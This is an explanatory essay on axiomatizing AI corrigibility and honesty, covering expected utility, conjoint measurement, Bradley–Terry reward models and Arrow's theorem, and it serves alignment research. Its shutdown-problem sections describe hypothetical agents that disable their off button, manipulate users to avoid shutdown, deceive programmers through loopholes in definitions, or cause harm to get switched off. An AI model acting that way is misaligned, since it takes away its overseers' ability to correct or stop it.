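# Axiomatizing Corrigibility and Honesty: Representation and Impossibility Theorems

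## Axioms, representation theorems and the two properties at issue

Decision theory studies how agents choose, or ought to choose, when they can't be sure what their choices will lead to. In much of the subject, a theorist states a few conditions on an agent's preferences, called axioms, and proves what follows from them. In the most famous result of this kind, from the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent satisfies four axioms exactly when it maximizes expected utility. Such an agent behaves as if it assigned a number to every outcome and always chose the option with the highest average number.

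Researchers in AI safety would like to define "corrigible" and "honest" with short lists of conditions, in the way that four conditions define "maximizes expected utility". Roughly, a corrigible agent tolerates correction, including being switched off, and perhaps helps with it, while an honest agent reports what it believes. These rough definitions are of little use to an engineer who has to train a system to have one of the properties and then check that the training worked. But several different lists might fit the same word equally well, or the natural list might contradict itself. The expected utility theorem is the best place to learn the methods for finding out.

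### Preferences and the four axioms

An agent weakly prefers X to Y if it ranks X at least as high as Y. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) follows standard practice in defining three other relations in terms of weak preference. The agent strictly prefers X to Y if it weakly prefers X to Y and doesn't weakly prefer Y to X. It is indifferent between X and Y if it weakly prefers each to the other. It has a preferential gap between them if it weakly prefers neither to the other.

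An agent with a gap between two options favours neither, as does an agent that is indifferent between them. The difference appears when one option gets slightly better. An indifferent agent will then prefer the improved option, whereas an agent with a gap may still have no preference. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) gives the example of someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still has none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. No assignment of numbers can represent these preferences, because pistachio would need the same number as each of the two mints, which would make the mints equal.

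The axioms concern lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives them, they run roughly as follows:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other.
- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y, and Y to Z, then it weakly prefers X to Z.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks B between A and C, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between B and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.
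- Independence: if the agent weakly prefers B to A, that ranking survives when both options give way, with the same probability, to any third option C.

Completeness rules out preferential gaps, and it matters here because some of the most developed work on corrigibility drops it. Its plausibility depends on what "prefers" means. If it means a considered judgment, completeness looks doubtful, because it isn't obvious that anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. If it means only what the agent would choose, completeness seems to hold automatically, since the agent has to choose something. Thornley also defines preference by behaviour, but a little more finely. The agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random. An agent can violate completeness on this definition, and an experimenter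 can observe the violation.

The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose someone ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. If they start with A, they will swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to get A back, leaving them with A and less money than before.

People who would cross a street to pick up a dropped $10 bill accept a small chance of death for $10, which is consistent with continuity. The axiom still seems wrong to some of them, because they think they would accept no such chance.

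Independence has the best-known counterexample, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In one version there are 100 tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. The second choice is between a lottery in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 pay $2,500, with the rest paying nothing. Many people take the certain money in the first choice and the 33 tickets in the second. But the two choices differ only in the payout on one block of 66 tickets, which is $2,400 in the first and nothing in the second, whichever option one takes. Independence implies that this block should not affect which option people prefer, so no assignment of utilities fits both preferences. Yet few people who choose this way think they have made a mistake.

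### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem concerns an agent's preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes. These preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that the agent weakly prefers lottery p to lottery q exactly when p's expected utility is at least as high as q's. The expected utility of p is the sum of p(x)·u(x) over all outcomes x, where p(x) is the probability of x under p.

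The theorem also has a uniqueness clause: if u represents the preferences, then so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. The unit and zero point of utility are therefore conventions, as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, and everything else is fixed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Any three numbers in the right order represent this ranking. To place Bangkok more precisely, we adjust the odds in a lottery over the other two cities until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok for certain. Once we have chosen utilities for Amsterdam and Cardiff, this indifference point fixes Bangkok's. If the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then setting u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1 gives u(Bangkok)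 = 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. If we set Amsterdam and Cardiff to 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok gets 4, which is again three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

The general proof repeats this step for every outcome. The worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between each outcome x and some gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and u(x) is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. By independence, the gamble can replace x in any lottery. Every lottery then reduces to a single chance of getting the best outcome rather than the worst, equal to the sum of p(x)·u(x), and the agent prefers the lottery with the greater chance. The averaging therefore follows from the substitution and does not have to be assumed.

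Without preferences over lotteries, completeness and transitivity give numbers that reflect only the order of the options, so averages of those numbers are meaningless. For example, a fifty-fifty gamble over options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while one over options numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the options in the same order but raises the second average to 5, which reverses the ranking of the gambles' averages. Even with preferences over lotteries, the theorem gives no absolute level of utility and no way to compare one agent's utilities with another's.

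Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, formalized the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every inference in a proof. Li's continuity axiom covers any three lotteries p, q and r where p is at least as good as q, q is at least as good as r, and p is strictly better than r. It requires some mixture of p and r to be strictly better than q. But q may be p itself, and then a mixture of p with something worse would have to be better than p, which independence forbids. As written, Li's axioms therefore hold only for an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries. This is easy to fix by requiring p to be strictly better than q, and q strictly better than r. The inferences are valid, but a computer can check only that a conclusion follows from the axioms as written. It cannot check that the axioms capture the intended concept, which will be much harder to establish for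 "corrigible" than for "continuous".

### Four kinds of theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result contains a representation theorem and a uniqueness theorem. A representation theorem shows that numbers of a stated form reproduce an ordering if (and sometimes only if) the ordering satisfies certain axioms. It would let a designer replace a vague target with a formula, since the formula holds whenever the axioms do. A uniqueness theorem shows how far those numbers can change and still reproduce the ordering. A designer needs one to know which features of the formula are facts about the agent and which are artefacts of the scale.

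A characterization theorem is a proof that exactly one rule, or one class of rules, satisfies a list of axioms. With such a theorem for honesty, a designer who accepted the axioms could stop looking for other designs, because any rule outside the class would break an axiom.

An impossibility theorem proves that nothing can satisfy every condition on a given list. Kenneth Arrow proved one for a handful of reasonable conditions on voting rules. Such a theorem can help a designer by showing that at least one of the listed conditions must be given up. Thornley uses the 2024 theorems on shutdown this way. They show that an agent will interfere with its own off button if it meets certain conditions, so we can be no more confident that an agent won't interfere than we are that it violates at least one of them.

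### Corrigibility, shutdownability and honesty

The technical sense of "corrigible" goes back to *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). A corrigible agent in this sense tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Soares and colleagues expected most agents to fail these conditions by default, because an agent that maximizes some utility function U will usually get more U if it keeps running and keeps its present goals.

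The four clauses need much more work before they can serve as an axiom system. Soares and colleagues wrote that corrigibility includes "at least" these four, so the list is open-ended. They also wrote that they were not yet sure what corrigible behaviour entails. They chose shutdown as a tractable case, treating it as the whole problem "in miniature", and stated five formal conditions on a utility function.

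Shutdownability is the narrower property of shutting down when asked and not interfering with the request. Some systems have it trivially. Thornley's example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which has no knowledge that people could shut it down and no means of stopping them. The difficulty starts with agents that have both. Thornley's shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues goals competently. The last condition rules out a machine that does nothing, which would meet the other two.

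Even this short list is open to dispute, and the competing positions call for different axioms. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replaces the button with any request to shut down, limits the demand to specified circumstances, and drops the ban on causing shutdown. Thorstad sees nothing wrong with an agent encouraging people to turn it off if its actions are about to lead to catastrophe. Soares and colleagues included the ban because an agent that wants its button pressed might deliberately do harm to get someone to press it.

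"Doesn't interfere" is also hard to define. An agent resists shutdown if it avoids early shutdown by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by satisfying its user. Thornley points out in the 2025 paper that the difference depends on what people want. An axiom that mentions resistance therefore reintroduces human preferences, which nobody knows how to write down.

An agent is honest if it reports what it believes, and truthful if it reports what is true. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30 percent is honest if she announces 30 percent and dishonest if she announces 90 percent, whether or not it rains. The distinction matters to a designer because an honest agent can still be badly informed, and no rule about reporting will fix that.

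To compare an agent's reports with its beliefs, we need a way to identify the beliefs, and decision theory offers one. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if preferences over acts with uncertain results satisfy a longer list of axioms, they determine a unique probability function and a utility function that is fixed up to unit and zero point. The idea is that someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails evidently thinks heads is more likely. Whether a trained AI system's preferences are orderly enough for this to work is an empirical question.

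Honesty overlaps with the second of Soares and colleagues' clauses, the one against deceiving programmers, but the two differ because one can mislead people while reporting only things one believes. Soares and colleagues also gave a reason to distrust defining deception and penalizing whatever meets the definition. An agent that still gains from its programmers' false beliefs will look for ways to produce them that the definition doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues wanted agents with no incentive to look for such ways. Their objection applies to a definition added to an agent with contrary goals. It has less force against the kind of axioms considered here, which constrain the agent's preferences themselves.

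### Constructive decision theory

Thornley (2024) calls this way of working constructive decision theory. It is about how people want artificial agents to behave and how to create agents that behave that way, whereas descriptive decision theory is about how people actually choose and normative decision theory is about how a rational agent would choose. One forerunner of the idea is *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2011), which describes Savage's theory as an inadequate account of human behaviour and better suited to serve as a normative theory or a "design principle" for AI. Blume, Easley and Halpern had already used the name in an unrelated sense in *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), which takes programs as the objects of choice and constructs the states and outcomes from preferences over those programs.

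Theorists in each branch test the same axiom differently. In descriptive theory, independence is false if people make Allais's choices. In normative theory, those choices alone don't refute the axiom, because the people making them may be irrational. Constructive theorists instead ask whether engineers can train an agent to satisfy or violate the axiom, and what the agent would then do.

An agent with incomplete preferences, or preferential gaps, can fall to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it paying for something it could have had for nothing. It can protect itself by resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers hold that resolute choice is irrational, because past events shouldn't affect one's present preferences. Thornley (2025) replies that this hardly matters here, because resolute choice is plainly possible, and if engineers can train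 an agent to do it, the money pump gives that agent no reason to fill in its gaps.

Thornley gives two reasons to think that short lists of conditions can be useful. First, von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage drew surprisingly strong conclusions from very little. Second, a condition like transitivity should be easier to instil through training than "always do what people want", because it doesn't refer to human values. Thornley expects a solution to the shutdown problem to consist of conditions on preferences, a proof that they produce shutdownable behaviour, and a training regimen that gets agents to satisfy them. Decision theorists know how to supply the first two. The training regimen has to come from machine learning, and without it the proof wouldn't apply to any agent that has been built.

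Thorstad argues that it takes substantial further assumptions to get from Thornley's theorems to the claim that catastrophic AI systems would be hard to shut down. One is that the agents would care little about human preferences even after an emphatic request to stop. He does not challenge Thornley's more familiar axioms.

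## Additive conjoint measurement: how an ordering yields numbers

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent compares lotteries, which already include numerical probabilities. Additive conjoint measurement starts with only a ranking of combinations of two factors, such as rewards of different sizes that arrive after different delays. If the ranking satisfies a few axioms, it determines how much each size and each delay contributes, on a scale that is almost unique. In this respect, conjoint measurement is a closer model than expected utility for a property like corrigibility, where people can often rank two cases but have no unit in which to measure either.

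### Measuring without joining things together

Physicists measure length by laying rods end to end. Comparing two rods side by side shows only which is longer, and any numbers in the right order record that. When rods are laid end to end, the number for the joined rod must also equal the sum of the numbers for its parts. Someone with copies of a standard rod can then count how many it takes to match a given rod, and can get any precision they like by using shorter standards.

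The British physicist Norman Campbell argued that psychologists couldn't measure anything in this sense, because nobody can lay one patient's pain end to end with another's. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, reduce the argument to three propositions: measurement requires a form of quantification that experiments can reject, joining objects together is the only known form, and psychology has no joining operation of its own. The psychologist S. S. Stevens replied that assigning numbers by any consistent rule counts as measurement. The theorists who developed conjoint measurement thought this conceded too much. They agreed with Campbell that assigning numbers requires an empirical justification, and they looked for one that didn't involve joining objects.

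The economist Gérard Debreu published an additive representation theorem in 1960, and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey proved a version independently in 1964. Debreu used topology to show how indifference curves could yield a utility scale. Luce and Tukey's version uses algebra and includes Debreu's as a special case.

Additive conjoint measurement uses one factor to measure differences in the other. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, illustrate this with a consultant choosing an office. For the consultant, a rise from 70 to 78 percent in the share of clients living nearby would exactly offset a commute of 25 minutes instead of 20. So would a rise from 78 to 88 percent. The two rises are therefore equal in value to the consultant, and we can work this out without having to add one office to another.

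David Krantz, Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky included the result in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), the first of three volumes. They also gave representation and uniqueness theorems for length, probability, differences and the dimensions of physics.

### The axioms and the theorem

Let a, b and c be levels of one factor and x, y and z levels of the other, and let (a, x) be the combination of a and x. Below, "at least" means "ranked at least as high as".

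- Weak order: the ranking of combinations is complete and transitive.
- Independence: if (a, x) is at least (b, x) for some x, the same holds for every x. Likewise, the ranking of x against y doesn't depend on the level of the other factor.
- Double cancellation: if (a, y) is at least (b, x), and (b, z) is at least (c, y), then (a, z) is at least (c, x).
- Restricted solvability: if a combination lies between (a, x) and (b, x), there is some level c for which (c, x) ties with it exactly. The same goes for the other factor.
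- Archimedean axiom: a series of equal steps that stays between two levels must be finite. In other words, enough small steps will get past any level.
- Both factors matter: changing the level of either one sometimes changes the ranking.

Preferences can easily violate independence. For example, a diner who wants red wine with beef and white wine with fish violates it, because the better wine depends on the dish. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that many decision analysts attribute such cases to a poor choice of factors, and would redescribe the options until the factors stopped interacting.

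The theorem is that if an ordering satisfies these axioms, there are functions f and g such that (a, x) is at least (b, y) exactly when f(a) + g(x) ≥ f(b) + g(y). It is easy to see why any ordering with such a scale satisfies double cancellation. The two premises become

f(a) + g(y) ≥ f(b) + g(x) and f(b) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(y).

If we add the two inequalities, f(b) and g(y) cancel, which leaves f(a) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(x). The hard part is showing that the axioms guarantee that f and g exist.

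The uniqueness clause is that the pairs of functions representing the same ordering are exactly those of the form αf + β and αg + γ, where α is positive and β and γ are any real numbers. The two factors share a unit, but each has its own arbitrary zero. We can therefore compare a step on one factor with a step on the other, as the consultant did with minutes and clients, but not the level f(a) with the level g(x), because that comparison depends on where we put the zeros. Bouyssou and Pirlot add that it makes no sense to ask which factor is "more important" in general, although people who design scoring systems often ask this.

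Even the plus sign is partly a convention, because replacing f and g with their exponentials turns the sum into a product and keeps the ordering the same. Physicists prefer the product for mass, which depends on an object's volume and on what it is made of. Luce and Suppes point out that if we rank combinations of volume and material on a balance, conjoint measurement gives each material a number, its density. Campbell had thought density could only be calculated from measurements of mass and volume.

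### How the proof builds the scale

We start with a combination (a₀, x₀) and a level a₁ that ranks above a₀. We take the step from a₀ to a₁ as the unit, so f(a₀) = g(x₀) = 0 and f(a₁) = 1. Next we find a level x₁ such that (a₀, x₁) ties with (a₁, x₀). The step from x₀ to x₁ is then equal to one unit, so g(x₁) = 1. We then find x₂ such that (a₀, x₂) ties with (a₁, x₁), which makes g(x₂) = 2, and so on. Measurement theorists call such a series of equal steps a standard sequence. In the same way, we can use the step from x₀ to x₁ to find a₂, a₃ and so on. Solvability guarantees that the levels we need exist, and the Archimedean axiom ensures that the steps can't continue forever without passing a given level.

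We now have a grid of combinations, and the numbers work only if combinations with equal totals tie. For totals of 1 and 2 they tie by construction. For a total of 3, (a₀, x₃) ties with (a₁, x₂) and (a₃, x₀) ties with (a₂, x₁), but we still need (a₁, x₂) to tie with (a₂, x₁). We know that (a₂, x₀) ties with (a₀, x₂), because both tie with (a₁, x₁), and that (a₀, x₁) ties with (a₁, x₀). Double cancellation lets us cancel a₀ and x₀, so (a₂, x₁) ties with (a₁, x₂). The same argument works across the rest of the grid, and repeating the procedure with smaller and smaller units fixes f and g everywhere else.

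The uniqueness clause holds because we chose only the two zeros, by picking a₀ and x₀, and the unit, by picking a₁. The ordering determined every other value. The proof uses double cancellation only on ties, so Bouyssou and Pirlot assume only this weaker version, the Thomsen condition.

Krantz noticed in 1964 that the mathematics of conjoint measurement could be reduced to that of length. Luce (1996), in *The Ongoing Dialog between Empirical Science and Measurement Theory*, describes a way of doing this that Holman published in 1971. To "join" two levels a and b of the first factor, we find the step on the second factor that matches the step from a fixed starting level a₀ to b. We then find the step on the first factor that starts from a and matches that second-factor step. The level where it ends is the result. Double cancellation guarantees that joining b to a gives the same result. So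 a ranking of combinations can contain an operation that behaves like laying rods end to end, even if nobody can physically join anything.

### A table that no sum can reproduce

Suppose someone ranks the nine combinations of three levels of each factor, with 9 as the highest rank:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| b | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| c | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The ranks rise along every row and down every column, so independence holds, but double cancellation fails. The pair (a, y) ranks above (b, x) (3 versus 2), and (b, z) ranks above (c, y) (8 versus 7). Double cancellation then requires (a, z) to rank at least as high as (c, x), but (a, z) has rank 4 and (c, x) has rank 5. No choice of f and g can therefore reproduce this table. The table satisfies the Thomsen condition trivially, because that condition applies only to ties and the table has none. Bouyssou and Pirlot use a very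 similar table to show that the Thomsen condition isn't enough for finite data.

If we swap the 4 and the 5, a sum can reproduce the ordering. Let f be 0, 4 and 6 for a, b and c, and let g be 0, 5 and 8 for x, y and z. The totals are 0, 5, 8 in the top row, 4, 9, 12 in the middle and 6, 11, 14 at the bottom, which puts the cells in the right order. But f = 0, 6, 10 and g = 0, 8, 13 also give the right order. b is two thirds of the way from a to c on the first scale and three fifths of the way on the second. The uniqueness clause fails here because the table has no ties from which to build a standard sequence.

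A table this small is also a weak test, because a ranking is more likely to pass by chance than it would be with a larger table. If we label the rows and columns in ascending order, 42 rankings without ties satisfy independence, and 36 of those also satisfy double cancellation. A ranking picked at random from the 42 would therefore pass six times out of seven.

### Which axioms data can refute

A few judgments from a person or a trained model can refute transitivity, independence or double cancellation, but not solvability or the Archimedean axiom. If an experimenter finds no level that produces an exact tie, one may still exist between the levels they tried. Refuting the Archimedean axiom would require observing an infinite series of steps, which nobody can do.

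The Archimedean axiom must hold whenever an additive scale exists, because finitely many equal steps add up to more than any fixed distance. Solvability is a structural axiom, an assumption that the set of options is rich enough for the proof to work. An additive scale can exist without it, as in the repaired table, which has almost none of the levels that solvability requires.

Bouyssou and Pirlot give an example of why theorists restrict solvability. A firm might rank investing in software above investing in cocaine, whatever the profits. Unrestricted solvability would require some profit large enough to make the cocaine project exactly as good as the software project. Restricted solvability requires such a tie only if some profit makes the cocaine project at least as good as the software project and another makes it no better. No profit makes it at least as good for this firm, so the restricted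 axiom doesn't require a tie.

Without solvability, neither double cancellation nor any other short list of conditions is enough to guarantee an additive representation. In 1964 the logician Dana Scott gave a hierarchy of cancellation conditions for finite data, one for each number m of comparisons. Each condition applies to any m comparisons in which every level appears as often among the left-hand options as among the right-hand ones. If a sum represents the ordering, the two sides have the same total, so the left-hand option can't be at least as good in every comparison and strictly better in one. For m = 2 this gives independence, and for m = 3 it includes double cancellation.

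Bouyssou and Pirlot state the resulting theorem that a complete ordering of a finite set has an additive scale if and only if it satisfies the condition for every m. No finite list of these conditions is enough for tables of every size, because for every m some finite ordering satisfies the condition at m and violates it at m + 1. For a table of fixed size, finitely many conditions are enough. In practice, a computer can use linear programming to check directly whether suitable values of f and g exist, without testing the conditions.

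The list of axioms is therefore short because solvability, which no experiment can directly test, replaces an endless list of conditions that experiments can test. Anyone who offers a short list of axioms for corrigibility should expect to be asked whether one of them is also an untestable substitute for many testable conditions.

### Three or more factors

The theorem gets simpler when at least three factors affect the ordering, because we no longer have to assume double cancellation. But independence now has to hold for pairs of factors as well as single ones, so the ranking of combinations of two factors can't depend on the level of any other factor.

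To see how this yields the version for ties, suppose that (a, y) ties with (b, x) and (b, z) ties with (c, y), whatever the level of the third factor. Choose levels u and v of the third factor so that z with u ties with x with v. Then

(a, y, v) ties with (b, x, v), which ties with (b, z, u), which ties with (c, y, u).

Since (a, y, v) ties with (c, y, u) and both contain y, independence lets us replace y with x in both, so (a, x, v) ties with (c, x, u). By the choice of u and v, (a, x, v) also ties with (a, z, u). So (a, z, u) ties with (c, x, u), and independence lets us drop u, so (a, z) ties with (c, x), as double cancellation requires.

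This result matters because many theories use additive representations. The additive form covers discounted utility when the factors are moments in time, and subjective expected utility when they are possible states of the world. Thornley's result about agents with no preference about when they are shut down also has an additive form. In each case, independence is the first condition to examine if the sum seems doubtful.

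### Luce's choice axiom and reward models

Conjoint measurement assumes that people rank options consistently, but they often choose differently on different occasions. In 1959 Luce published an axiom for such choices, under which the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. If someone picks a twice as often as b when c is available, they also pick a twice as often as b when it isn't.

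Suppose every item has some chance of being chosen, and let v(a) be the probability of choosing a from the full set. In a smaller set S, the odds between any two items stay the same and the probabilities still sum to 1, so the probability of choosing a from S is v(a) divided by the sum of v over S. For example, if three items have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, removing the last leaves the other two with about 67 and 33 percent. The choice probabilities determine v up to multiplication by a positive constant.

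For two items the formula is v(a) / (v(a) + v(b)), which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had already proposed for paired comparisons in 1952. AI developers use this Bradley–Terry model to train reward models, which score a language model's answers. People say which of two answers they prefer, and the developers fit a reward r so that the probability of preferring a to b is 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))), which is the same formula with r = log v. Because v is unique up to a multiplier, r is unique up to an added constant, so differences in reward are meaningful but the zero point is arbitrary.

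The model implies that odds multiply, which can be tested. If people prefer a to b by 2 to 1 and b to c by 3 to 1, they should prefer a to c by 6 to 1. Pooling raters' choices can break this rule even if each rater satisfies it. Suppose half the raters prefer a to b by 9 to 1 and are evenly split between b and c, while the other half are evenly split between a and b and prefer b to c by 9 to 1. Both groups then prefer a to c by 9 to 1. The pooled figures are 70 percent for a over b, 70 percent for b over c and 90 percent for a over c. Given the first two figures, the rule predicts about 84 percent for the third, so no reward function fits all three exactly.

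The standard counterexample to the axiom involves near-duplicates. Suppose a commuter takes the car and a red bus equally often. If the bus company paints half its buses blue, the axiom implies that the car's share will fall from a half to a third, even though the commuter doesn't care about the colour. This is less of a problem for reward models trained on pairs, because the raters never choose from larger sets.

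### The revolution that never happened

In 1992 the psychologist Norman Cliff called abstract measurement theory a revolution that never happened. Few psychologists had used conjoint measurement to establish a scale. It did find other uses, though these fell well short of what its founders had hoped for. Luce mentions a "cottage industry" of business applications, and Krantz used it to prove the representation theorem for prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk.

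Error is one obstacle. *Is Error Fatal to Interval Measurement?* quotes Cliff's 1993 view that the evidence for equal-interval scales of test scores is uncompelling "because of the amount of error involved". Swapping two neighbouring ranks turned a table with no additive representation into an additive one, and human judgments can easily vary by that much. Luce acknowledged in 1996 that dealing with error might require something quite different from the classical methods, and statisticians have since devised tests of the cancellation axioms that allow for noise.

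Standard sequences are also hard to build with real people. Bouyssou and Pirlot say that decision analysts seldom use them. People have to judge when two hypothetical options are exactly tied, and a mistake in the first step carries over into the later ones.

Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, argues that psychologists who build tests take for granted that attributes such as ability are quantities, when they might merely be ordered. He says the field has made no serious attempt to test this hypothesis and hardly recognizes that it is one. Shalizi similarly says that the theory turned questions about the validity of psychological tests into scientific ones, and that psychologists conspicuously failed to take them up.

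*Why psychometrics is not pathological* defends item response theory, which models a person's answers in terms of their ability and the difficulty of each question. Researchers routinely test these models against data. The tests can't isolate the assumption that ability is a quantity, but they do test it together with the model's other assumptions. I don't think this fully answers Michell.

A model can fit well because its other assumptions are flexible, and when it fits badly, it is unclear which assumption failed. Testing double cancellation directly avoids both problems.

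Günter Trendler argued in 2019 that conjoint measurement can't work in psychology. *Conjoint measurement underdone* (2019) replies that the assumption of quantity is still potentially testable by conjoint methods. Krantz and Thomas Wallsten, who also replied to Trendler, shared the disappointment but thought that expectations had been too high. People measured successfully in geometry and physics long before anyone wrote down axioms for measurement. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it also implies that physical measurement didn't owe its success to axioms.

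### What a comparable result for corrigibility would need

Applying additive conjoint measurement to corrigibility would require an ordering that people can observe without first settling what "corrigible" means. For example, experimenters could vary how emphatically a user asks an AI agent to stop and how much of its task is unfinished, then rank the combinations by how often the agent stops. If the ranking passed the cancellation tests, they could work out how much extra emphasis offsets a given amount of unfinished work. If it failed, no score that adds the contributions of emphasis and unfinished work would describe the agent correctly. Error should be less of an obstacle than it was in psychology, because experimenters can put the same model in the same situation thousands of times.

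This scale would still measure only compliance, which is one part of corrigibility as Soares and colleagues define it. An agent could stop whenever asked and still deceive its programmers.

Uniqueness would be harder to get, because many of the factors that matter for safety have only two levels. For example, an agent either disables its off button or leaves it alone. Suppose it ranks every outcome in which it leaves the button alone above every outcome in which it disables it, and otherwise prefers better task performance. An additive scale can represent this ordering if performance contributes something between 0 and 1 and leaving the button alone contributes 1, but a contribution of 1,000 for leaving it alone works equally well. A designer who raised this "weight on safety" from 1 to 1,000 would not change any of the agent's choices between guaranteed outcomes. The number would matter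 only if the agent had to choose between lotteries, such as a small risk of disabling the button and a certain loss of performance.

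## Arrow's theorem and the axioms of social choice

While conjoint measurement determines how much each factor contributes to a single ranking, social choice theory studies how to combine several people's rankings into one. A company that trains a reward model on the judgments of many raters faces this problem, and so does anyone designing an agent that should accept correction from more than one person. The subject's best-known result is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, published in 1951.

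### Arrow's conditions and the three-voter cycle

Arrow considered a fixed set of options and a finite number of people who each rank them, possibly with ties. He wanted a rule that turns any list of such rankings into a ranking for society as a whole. Earlier theorists, from Condorcet and Borda in the eighteenth century onwards, had taken particular voting methods and studied their properties. Arrow started with the properties and looked for methods that have them. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives them, his conditions are:

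- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible list of rankings.
- Social ordering: society's ranking is always complete and transitive.
- Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does society.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: society's ranking of x against y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
- No dictator: there is nobody whose strict preferences society always shares.

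The theorem is that no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are at least three options and at least two people. People often count only four conditions, because Arrow built social ordering into his definition of a rule. He called the conditions "value judgments" and accepted that a good rule might sometimes violate one.

Condorcet's example from 1785 shows how Arrow's axioms conflict. Ann ranks three options ABC, from best to worst, Bob ranks them BCA, and Cat ranks them CAB. By two votes to one, they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Majority voting satisfies Pareto and independence and has no dictator, but here it produces a cycle instead of a ranking.

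The Borda count avoids cycles by giving each option two points for a first place and one for a second. All three options then tie on three points. But suppose Bob changes his mind about C and now ranks the options BAC. A gets four points and B gets three, so society now prefers A to B, although nobody has changed how they rank A against B. The Borda count therefore violates independence.

### The proof through decisive groups

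The proof shows that any rule satisfying the other conditions has a dictator. A group is decisive if, for any x and y, society prefers x to y whenever all the group's members do, whatever anyone else thinks. By Pareto, the group containing everyone is decisive. The proof shrinks this group, keeping it decisive, until only one person is left.

This requires the lemma that a group G is decisive if it gets its way on one pair of options when everyone else has the opposite preference. Suppose society prefers x to y when everyone in G does and everyone else prefers y to x. Take two other options, a and b, and let the members of G rank the four in the order a, x, y, b. Everyone else ranks a above x, y above x, and y above b, but can rank a and b either way. Society prefers a to x and y to b by Pareto, and x to y by assumption, so it prefers a to b by transitivity. Since this holds however the others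 rank a and b, independence implies that society prefers a to b whenever everyone in G does. Similar arguments cover pairs that include x or y.

Take a decisive group with at least two members and split it into two smaller groups. Give the first group Ann's ranking (ABC), the second Bob's (BCA) and everyone else Cat's (CAB). Both smaller groups prefer B to C, so society does too. If society also prefers A to C, it agrees with the first group against everyone else, so the first group is decisive by the lemma. If society doesn't prefer A to C, then C is at least as good as A, so society prefers B to A by transitivity. Only the second group has that preference, so it is decisive. Either way a smaller group is decisive, and repeating the argument leaves a dictator.

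The step from "society doesn't prefer A to C" to "C is at least as good as A" uses completeness. Without completeness, society could rank x at least as high as y exactly when everyone does. This rule satisfies all the other conditions, but it leaves a preferential gap wherever two people disagree.

### What the same method can establish: May and Harsanyi

With only two options there can be no cycle. In 1952 Kenneth May characterized majority rule for this case, proving that it is the only rule that satisfies three conditions for every list of votes. Anonymity means that it doesn't matter who casts which vote. Neutrality means that swapping the names of the options swaps the result. Positive responsiveness means that if x is tied or ahead and a voter shifts towards it, x wins.

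In the proof, anonymity implies that only the number of votes for each option matters, and neutrality then implies that equal numbers give a tie. If x has more votes than y, there would be a tie without the surplus voters. When their votes are added back one at a time, positive responsiveness implies that the first makes x win and the rest keep it ahead.

John Harsanyi proved a representation theorem for societies in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that society's do too. Suppose also that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is. Then society's utility function is a weighted sum of individual ones:

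U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c.

The indifference condition implies that society's utility for a lottery depends only on the individuals' utilities for it. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each person's utility for the toss is the average of their utilities for the two lotteries, weighted by the coin's probabilities. The same holds for society's utility. The only functions that preserve all such averages are weighted sums plus a constant.

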